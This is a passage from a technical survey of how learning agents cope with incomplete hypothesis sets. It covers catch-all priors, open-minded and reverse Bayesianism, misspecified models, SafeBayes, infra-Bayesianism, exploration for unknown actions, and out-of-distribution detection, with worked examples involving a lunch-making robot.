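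$$P(\text{catch-all} \mid E) = \frac{0.1x}{0.1x + 0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.45 \times 0.02}$$

If $x$ is 0.001, the catch-all's probability falls below 0.01. If $x$ is 0.5, it rises to 0.79, and the robot should stop treating him for either of the listed causes. The evidence doesn't determine $x$, because $x$ is an average over explanations the robot hasn't considered, weighted by how plausible they would be if it had considered them.

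Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists should compare hypotheses only with each other, since the catch-all then cancels out. In the example, low blood sugar is now twice as probable as dehydration whatever $x$ is. This ratio is enough to choose between two theories but not to decide whether to call a doctor, because a doctor is most useful if both are wrong.

### Unconceived alternatives

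Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that in fundamental science the catch-all deserves a lot of probability. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. According to Stanford, they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. One of his main cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which particles from all over a parent's body pass to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because of a common cause. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

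Some critics reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so past failures are a poor guide. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists less willing to explore unusual theories. Others argue that the parts of old theories responsible for their success tend to survive in the new ones. That would be a reason to trust much of what scientists now believe, though the argument would be stronger if someone could identify those parts in advance. Stanford's argument also doesn't apply when people have good reason to think that they have listed all the likely explanations, as a mechanic may for a car that won't start.

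*The No Alternatives Argument* (Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, 2015) offers a partial defence of elimination. It shows that a hard but unsuccessful search for rivals to a theory can raise the theory's probability, provided scientists are unsure how many rivals there are. The reasoning resembles the earlier inference from a blank allergy record. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a serious rival exists. If the search would have found it with probability 0.9, an unsuccessful search cuts that chance to about 0.09. If the search would have found it with probability 0.2, the chance falls only to 0.44. Stanford's history suggests that for fundamental theories the probability of finding a rival is closer to 0.2, so his critics need evidence about how good scientists are at finding rivals, which an unsuccessful search can't provide.

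### Adding a hypothesis partway through

If someone later thinks of the grapefruit, the robot has to add a new hypothesis to a calculation that has already used some of the evidence. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed rules for doing this in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). They called their approach *open-minded Bayesianism* and gave three versions of it.

The *vocal* version includes the catch-all in every calculation, with symbols for its unknown probability and predictions. A new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's share. The *silent* version leaves the catch-all out and treats all probabilities as conditional on the current list. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it whatever probability seems right and scales the others down in proportion. For example, if dehydration has probability 1/3 and low blood sugar 2/3, and the agent gives the grapefruit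 0.4, the first two fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

The *hybrid* version is silent until a new hypothesis arrives. The agent then takes a prior for it from the catch-all's share, as in the vocal version, and works out how the old evidence would have changed that prior.

If the true hypothesis is on an ordinary Bayesian agent's list from the start, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded agent has the same guarantee after the true hypothesis is added. It does if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the silent and hybrid versions lack this guarantee if new hypotheses can keep arriving forever. They left out the vocal version because it is unclear how to analyse the convergence of probabilities that nobody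 has specified.

A simple example shows how the silent version fails. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and the agent already has the right hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.2. Its probability for tails is then at least 0.2, although the true probability is 0.1. No amount of data prevents this error, because new proposals keep coming.

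One might expect the hybrid version to escape, since the catch-all has only a limited amount of prior to give away. But someone who has already seen the data can propose a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. Take a fair coin and ten tosses. The true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A new hypothesis, made to measure, gives it a probability of 1. If the newcomer has a prior of only 0.01 and the true hypothesis has the rest, its probability after the ten tosses is

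$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{1024}} \approx 0.91$$

If the new hypothesis also gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss, the agent's probability for heads jumps to about 0.86. The new hypothesis soon loses its lead because it predicts badly, but then another one is added. Giving each new hypothesis half the prior of the one before doesn't help much, because every extra toss halves the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis gives to the whole sequence. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's construction, the gaps between new hypotheses only need to get slightly longer each time for this to keep happening.

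They fix this by not counting old evidence in favour of a new hypothesis. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted past tosses exactly as well as the agent did. The hypothesis therefore starts with a probability equal to its prior, 0.01 instead of 0.91, and the agent's probability for heads moves only from 0.5 to 0.504. After that, the hypothesis can gain probability only by predicting later tosses well. The catch-all's share is also limited, so new hypotheses can't repeatedly come to dominate the agent's predictions. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that this *forward-looking* agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list. They conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

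The repair has a drawback, because old evidence sometimes ought to count. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and most people regard Einstein's explanation of it in 1915 as strong support for general relativity. A forward-looking agent would give the theory no credit for this, because the data came first. But Einstein had not adjusted his theory to fit Mercury, whereas the made-to-measure coin hypothesis was constructed only to fit its data. An agent could treat the two kinds of hypothesis differently if it knew where each came from. The guarantee also depends on someone eventually proposing the truth, and doesn't cover what a learner converges to when every hypothesis on its list is false.

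### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached a similar rule by asking how a rational person's choices should change when they become aware of something new. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) called their answer *reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. When awareness grows, states appear, and the old ones shrink in proportion. For any two events $A$ and $B$ in the old set of states, both with positive probability:

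$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

In their framework, a state specifies what each available act would lead to. Suppose the robot can cook fish or pasta and has thought of two results, a good lunch and a bad one. Each dish can turn out either way, so there are four states, with probabilities of, say, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot then realises that a lunch could make someone ill. With three possible results for each dish, there are nine states. If the five new states get a total probability of 0.1, the probabilities of the old four become 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09.

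Discovering a third dish works differently because it splits each old state into two, one in which the new dish turns out well and one in which it doesn't. Three dishes with two possible results each give eight states. The state with probability 0.4 might split into states with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15, but the two must still add up to 0.4. In both cases, the rule limits how the old probabilities can change but doesn't determine the new ones, so the robot still has to judge how likely illness is.

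Anna Mahtani (2021) showed that the rule gives absurd results if it applies to every proposition a person had already considered, as it does in a general version that Richard Bradley defends. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until then, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each had the same probability as "the landlord is singing". If both ratios must stay at one to one, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must still be equally probable, so the probability that another tenant is singing must be zero.

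Karni and Vierø's own version avoids this because it applies to sets of old states, not to sentences. The old state in which Bob sings and the old state in which the landlord sings keep the same relative probability, while "a tenant is singing" now covers an additional state. But an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences has to know which sentences now cover more states. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on the general rule picks out the right propositions in every case, and that one must look at the attitudes people already had, in some sense, towards things they were unaware of.

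Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) object to the rule even when no category widens. In one of their examples, you are wondering what the local cinema is showing, and you consider French and German films, thrillers and comedies. You then realise that the difficulty of the language will also matter. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so the language is probably easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely. If you now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and thrillers 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard, the probability of a thriller becomes

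$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

The ratio of thrillers to comedies has risen from 1 to about 1.6, which seems reasonable. You always knew the owner's tastes, but you had no reason to connect them with the genre until you thought about difficulty.

A defender can split the change into two steps, first adding the new distinction with the old ratios intact and then updating on the fact about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that there is no general way to separate the two steps, because becoming aware of a possibility often means seeing what one's existing knowledge implies about it. Keeping the old ratios is therefore a sensible default for an agent only if the new possibility doesn't change how it should read its existing records. The grapefruit does change this, because once the robot knows that grapefruit can interact with the medicine, it should go back through months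 of breakfast records that had seemed irrelevant to the dizziness.

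## Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

An open-minded Bayesian agent can recover from an incomplete list of hypotheses once someone adds the true one. An agent that acts in the real world may never be given the true hypothesis, in which case every hypothesis on its list will remain false no matter how much it observes.

Most guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Even when this assumption holds, the agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. If realizability fails, the model is *misspecified*.

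### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

An agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. An exact model of the lunch robot's kitchen would have to include the robot and everything else in the kitchen, and still fit inside the robot. Even if it did fit, and the robot could use it to predict its own action at noon, the robot could adopt the rule of doing the opposite, and the model would be wrong. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives both arguments. Other agents cause the same problem. If Ana could predict Ben perfectly, Ben could not have a perfect model of Ana, because that model would contain a perfect model of Ben.

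A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can identify a true hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and lines. It returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits ten points that are all joined, the answer is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a single query identifies the function. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, because nobody is likely to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for a robot in a kitchen, although it is a judgement about realistic hypotheses and not a theorem.

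### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 and that it has probability 0.7. It starts with equal priors and sees 50 heads in 100 flips. The odds in favour of 0.4 are then

$$\frac{0.4^{50} \times 0.6^{50}}{0.7^{50} \times 0.3^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50} \approx 794$$

The agent is 99.9% sure of something false. If the next 100 flips also give 50 heads, the odds rise to about 630,000 to 1. Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the calculation gives no sign that both are wrong.

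Now someone offers the agent a bet that pays $0.80 if the coin lands tails and costs $1 if it lands heads. The agent expects to gain $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.08$ dollars a flip, but it loses 10 cents a flip on average. Further flips will make it more confident in the hypothesis it chose. It would have declined the bet if it had believed the hypothesis it rejected, 0.7.

The agent preferred 0.4 because it is closer to the truth as measured by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $P^*$ and a hypothesis $P_\theta$, this is

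$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P^*(x) \ln \frac{P^*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

The divergence measures how much less log probability the hypothesis gives each observation, on average, than the truth does. The divergence from the fair coin to the hypothesis 0.4 is about 0.020, and to 0.7 it is about 0.087. The difference is 0.0668 per flip, or 6.68 over 100 flips, and $e^{6.68}$ is about 794.

This is an instance of a general result. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews theorems showing that, under regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model settles around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth.

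One condition is that a single hypothesis is closest to the truth. If the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, a fair coin is exactly between them, and the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. An excess of ten heads is not unusual after 100 flips, and it makes the odds about 58 to 1 for 0.6. An excess of 100 is just as ordinary after 10,000 flips, and it makes the odds about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The agent will keep switching forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

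Simple versions of the result also assume that the observations come independently from one fixed distribution. Gelb considers an agent that makes this assumption about a coin and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's prediction settles at 1/2, a reasonable approximation. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, which does not appear in the next run. The runs double in length, so the agent is wrong for longer each time.

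### What a posterior means when every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call a situation *M-open* when someone updates a model they know is misspecified. Jewson credits the term to Bernardo and Smith (1994). Updating such a model raises the question of what the probabilities mean, since an agent that knows both coin hypotheses are false can hardly believe one of them with 99.9% confidence.

One answer treats Bayes' rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all possible ways $q$ of spreading weight over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

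$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\ln p(y \mid \theta)\right] + D(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $y$ is the data and $\pi$ is the prior. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Nothing here requires a true hypothesis. The 99.9% becomes a weight instead of a degree of belief, and it is a sensible weight only for someone who wants to measure fit in this way.

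The penalty $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few odd readings can determine which hypothesis scores best. Some methods therefore replace it with a milder loss. These methods also require choosing the loss's scale, because doubling a loss concentrates the posterior more, even though it doesn't change which hypothesis minimises the loss.

Misspecification also makes the agent's margins of error unreliable. Suppose a thermometer's software stores every reading twice, and the agent treats all the stored readings as independent, so it counts twice as much data as it has. With many readings, its 95% interval for the temperature contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Collecting more readings doesn't fix this, because the software stores those twice as well. As Jewson notes, a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but a misspecified model generally remains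 a problem.

### When the posterior misses even the closest hypothesis

In the coin example, the agent at least ended up with the better of its two hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed that ordinary Bayesian regression can fail to end up with the best of its hypotheses.

In the simplest example, the curve to learn is the flat line $y = 0$. For each data point, the computer tosses a coin. On heads, it picks $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and sets $y$ to zero plus some noise. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, which is false because the points at (0, 0) have none. The flat line is among these polynomials, is the closest hypothesis to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence and gives the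 best predictions of $y$. Yet with 100 data points, the learner learns a wavy curve that predicts badly. Given only the noisy points, it does very well, even though the removed points lie exactly on the right line.

The problem comes from averaging the predictions of many wavy curves that pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere. The averaged prediction has a narrow spread near zero and a wide one elsewhere, which matches the true pattern of noise better than any single curve on the list can. This mixture gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, so it gets more posterior weight, even though its average curve predicts $y$ less accurately.

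In the main experiments, only four inputs affected $y$, and the learner could use up to 50 or 100. Standard Bayes performed excellently with either number when the noise assumption was true, but did badly when it was false. It then recovered only with very large samples, and needed even larger ones with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, but their evidence for this is only experimental. They call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this.

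Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

A learning rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at a rate of 0 the agent never learns. In the thermometer example, a rate of 1/2 exactly cancels the double counting. In general, nobody knows the right rate in advance. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and measures how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict the next data point. Because it scores the hypotheses one at a time, a mixture of bad curves doesn't score better just because their average predicts well.

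For the polynomials, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. Choosing the rate by Bayesian methods did not lower it nearly enough.

However, a lower rate only delays the mistake, because the true hypothesis is still missing. With a rate of 0.4, the coin agent's odds after 100 flips are about 14 to 1 instead of 794 to 1, but they reach 794 to 1 after 250 flips.

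### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They start with an agent that may be unable to learn everything about a sequence of bits but can still learn that every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that the use of sets came from imprecise probability theory, which had been used mostly by economists and decision theorists.

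The agent has a prior over these sets but no probabilities for the distributions within each one. It judges a policy by the worst distribution in each set and averages the results. If set $S_i$ has weight $w_i$ and $U$ is the reward, the value of a policy is

$$V(\text{policy}) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in S_i} \mathbb{E}_P[U \mid \text{policy}]$$

Suppose one set contains every coin whose probability of heads stays between 0.45 and 0.55 on every flip, including the fair coin and coins whose bias drifts within that range. If the agent is sure that the actual coin is in this set, it values the earlier bet on tails at its worst-case expected value, $0.45 \times 0.8 - 0.55 \times 1 = -0.19$ dollars, and declines.

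A Bayesian with a finer list of biases would decline that bet too. Gelb describes a bet that is harder for a Bayesian to handle. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of 1/2 that the answer is yes. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and the opponent, chooses one question to ask. The opponent may answer or refuse. A correct answer wins $1.10, and a wrong answer loses $1.

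Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one of "yes" and "no" has a probability of 1/2 or more under that distribution, so Bob always expects to gain at least 5 cents. But Omega can foresee what Bob would answer to each question and will ask one that he gets wrong, if there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his actual expected result is

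$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

To refuse, Bob would have to believe that his own answer affects which answer is correct. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, instead uses the set of all distributions that Bob might have had. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set contains a distribution in which Omega picks the question she would get wrong. Betting is therefore worth −0.475 in the worst case and refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

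Updating a set of distributions takes more than updating each one. Kosoy and Appel give an example with a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly right, so the agent only has to work out what to say when it shows heads.

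Suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent considers only what it can still earn, either answer could earn 0 in the worst case, so it has no reason to prefer one. But before the flip, it would have had a preference, because the two environments differ in what they pay on tails. To stay consistent with its earlier plan, the agent has to keep adding in the expected reward from the outcome that did not happen:

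| Answer when the coin shows heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In each sum, the first number is the expected reward from tails and the second is the expected reward from heads. The agent should say "tails". An infra-Bayesian agent therefore stores this extra number alongside each distribution.

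### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems concern *regret*, the difference between how well an agent does and how well it would have done with the best policy for the true hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some learning method makes the average regret shrink towards zero as the agent's lifetime grows, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. In infra-Bayesianism, both performances are the worst case that the true set allows.

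Matolcsi proved learnability for the simplest case, the *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions and nothing carries over between turns. The agent takes the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often. Kosoy proved a more general result for environments with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other.

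Later work measures how fast regret shrinks. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an algorithm with an upper bound on regret for a family of bandits in which each action has its own unknown set of distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes environments with several states, where a hypothesis may make a prediction about only one recommended action in each state. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the learner has to discover the set but is measured only against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. That target is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight, but it makes the guarantee very weak when the true set permits almost anything.

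Matolcsi calls the current guarantees "pretty weak" but still an improvement on classical theory. A classical agent can have low regret in every environment on its list and behave absurdly in others. Suppose the list contains only bandits, and one action always has a higher loss than another. A policy that takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1 has almost no regret in these environments, because a bandit's random observations soon break the pattern. In an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

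If the alternating world is added to the list, the same problem arises with more complicated patterns. Matolcsi's example is a sequence with 1s at every position not divisible by a square above 1, and 0s elsewhere. Suppose each 1 also harms the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this pattern among its hypotheses. It can use the set of sequences in which every position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0 and anything may happen elsewhere. An adversary confined to that set could make two-thirds of the observations 1s. Matolcsi's pattern has only 61% 1s, but if the agent had a flaw triggered by the pattern, it would also take the worse action on every turn. Overall, this would be worse for the agent than facing two-thirds 1s without triggering the flaw. A policy with the flaw therefore has high regret for that set, and learning the set rules the policy out.

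The protection can fail when things go better than the agent's hypotheses explain. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns it. The rain then stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If the benefit of these surprises outweighs the harm of a burn, the agent could touch the stove and still do no worse than the worst case, so the limit on regret no longer rules out touching it.

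A defender of the theory replied that touching the stove is exploration, which any learner needs. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored and been burned many times. The defender then argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it, and proposed a stricter requirement to exclude other algorithms. He or she later withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses can both be true of the same world and call for different policies. The exchange ended with the suggestion that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be certain that touching the stove has no benefit. A designer who needs an agent to avoid a particular action therefore can't rely on a limit on total regret.

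None of these theorems covers irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one environment, pressing the left button on the first turn leads to the best possible outcome forever and pressing the right button leads to the worst, while in a second environment the buttons are swapped. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent can't learn which environment it is in until it presses a button. Classical and infra-Bayesian theory both assume that there are no such traps, but Matolcsi notes that the real world is full of them, most notably death.

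### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. Given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

In one test, the first of two slot-machine arms paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities on every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It was compared with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, some of which chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior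 would also have chosen the second arm.

The other main test had a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. The reported figures imply a chance of 1% and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probabilities for whether the world was safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior. The table gives results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest value by their own calculations:

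| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm, usually until it learned from a disaster what kind of world it was in. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this, but it gave up nearly all the benefit of the better arm in mostly safe worlds.

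Pulling the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 on average in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 5% prior on the risky world would also have been cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent is therefore most useful to a designer who can't say whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

Aryal and colleagues describe the 1% prior as misspecified, but the risky world was among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses, so the truth was realizable. The experiment shows the harm from a badly wrong prior, not from a missing hypothesis. If nobody had thought of the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent would not have considered the risky world either, unless one of its sets was broad enough to include it. The infra-Bayesian agent also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of turns.

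### Actions the agent does not know exist

An agent can also be missing an action. Suppose the lunch robot can twist a jar lid but doesn't know it could loosen the lid with hot water first. It may perfectly predict the result of every action on its list and still never open the jar.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study agents that know their list of actions may be incomplete. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. Halpern and colleagues add an action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. A robot might explore by trying sequences of basic movements. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) points out that the number of possible sequences is typically enormous and only a few are useful.

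The main quantity is $D(j,t)$, the probability that the $t$-th attempt to explore reveals a new action if $j$ actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. How it changes with $t$ depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out, while someone looking for a proof may reasonably become less hopeful after each failed attempt. Random tries in a fixed space have a constant chance of success.

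Suppose one action is missing and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability that $t$ attempts all fail is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

An agent's chance of finding the missing action is always below 1/2, even if it explores forever. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the sum of these probabilities. Leaving aside trivial cases, an agent can learn to play near-optimally if and only if

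$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

Near-optimal play means coming as close as one likes to the best achievable average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The speed depends on how fast the sum grows:

| $D(1,t)$ | Sum | Chance of still missing the action after 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99.9% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | infinite | 0.6% | 135 |
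| $1/(t+1)$ | infinite | 1% | 999 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | finite | 50.5% | impossible |

If the sum up to attempt $T$ grows at least as fast as $\log T$, as in the first two rows, the agent can learn in polynomial time. If it grows only as fast as $\log \log T$, learning can take exponential time. In that case, Halpern and colleagues say, a robot's designers should program the useful actions into it.

The URMAX algorithm doesn't require the number of actions as an input. For $N$ states and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, it explores each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$. If it has found nothing new by then, it stops exploring that state and in effect treats the state's list of actions as complete. With 10 states, a failure probability of 0.05 and a constant discovery probability of 0.05, it stops exploring a state after 134 unsuccessful attempts.

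Exploring is safer in the model than it often is in practice, because trying something new in the model never changes the state. A real robot that experiments with a jar can break it. The agent also needs a good estimate of $D$, which is hard to get for actions it has never thought of. If the robot assumes a discovery probability of 0.05 and the true figure is 0.005, it will still stop after 134 attempts and will miss the action about half the time.

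## Noticing what falls outside the model

A robot that has stopped exploring may get no sign that it missed an action. Other gaps in a model do leave signs, such as an object that looks unlike anything in the training data or an action with a result the agent didn't predict. An agent that notices such a sign can slow down or ask for help, even if it can't tell what its model lacks.

### A fixed list of labels

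The lunch robot's camera system sorts every bulb into onion, shallot or garlic. For each photo, a neural network computes a score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the *softmax* function turns the three scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the highest can never fall below 1/3. They also depend only on the differences between the scores:

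| Photo | Scores (onion, shallot, garlic) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| an onion | 8, 6, 5.5 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 |
| a daffodil bulb | 1, −1, −1.5 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 |

The daffodil's scores are all much lower, which might have been a warning, but softmax removes that information. The 0.82 is the probability that the bulb is an onion if it is one of the three kinds on the list, and it doesn't measure how likely the bulb is to be some other kind.

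In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined a more demanding task, *open-set recognition*, in which a classifier has to label the known classes correctly and also reject items from classes missing from its training data. They argued that the classifier should avoid giving known labels to inputs far from any training example. That would help it reject a fork left among the bulbs, but a daffodil bulb is harder to reject because it looks so much like an onion. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a closely related task, a system decides whether an input comes from a different source than its training data.

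### Choosing a threshold

The best-known detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest softmax probability as a measure of familiarity:

1. Train the classifier on the listed classes.
2. Run it on new photos of those classes and record the highest probability for each photo.
3. Choose a threshold that 95% of these photos exceed.
4. For any later photo, give the most probable label if its probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, report the object as unfamiliar.

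The designer can set the rate of false alarms in step 3 using only familiar photos, but the rate of missed novelties depends on what turns up later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of missed novelties for 14 image models. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, this detector and similar ones accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Some of the similar detectors use the scores before softmax, which would have shown that the daffodil in the table was unfamiliar.

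Suppose the robot sees 10,000 bulbs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and misses 60% of those at the 95% setting. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups, other thresholds would give these results:

| Familiar bulbs accepted | False alarms | Unfamiliar bulbs caught | Unfamiliar bulbs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 18 | 82 |
| 95% | 495 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 1,980 | 71 | 29 |

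At the 95% setting, only 40 of the 535 alarms are correct, or about 7%. A person who has to check all of them may soon stop looking carefully.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector in the table scores about 0.84, which sounds better than missing 60 bulbs out of 100, though both figures describe the same detector. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a network trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. Even on this easy test, the network classified some of the pictures as digits with very high confidence. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 would still miss about 15% of unfamiliar inputs at the 95% setting.

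### When detection can be learned

A better algorithm can't remove all of these errors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the designer wants to allow for. They prove that no method can do this if the designer allows for every possible combination.

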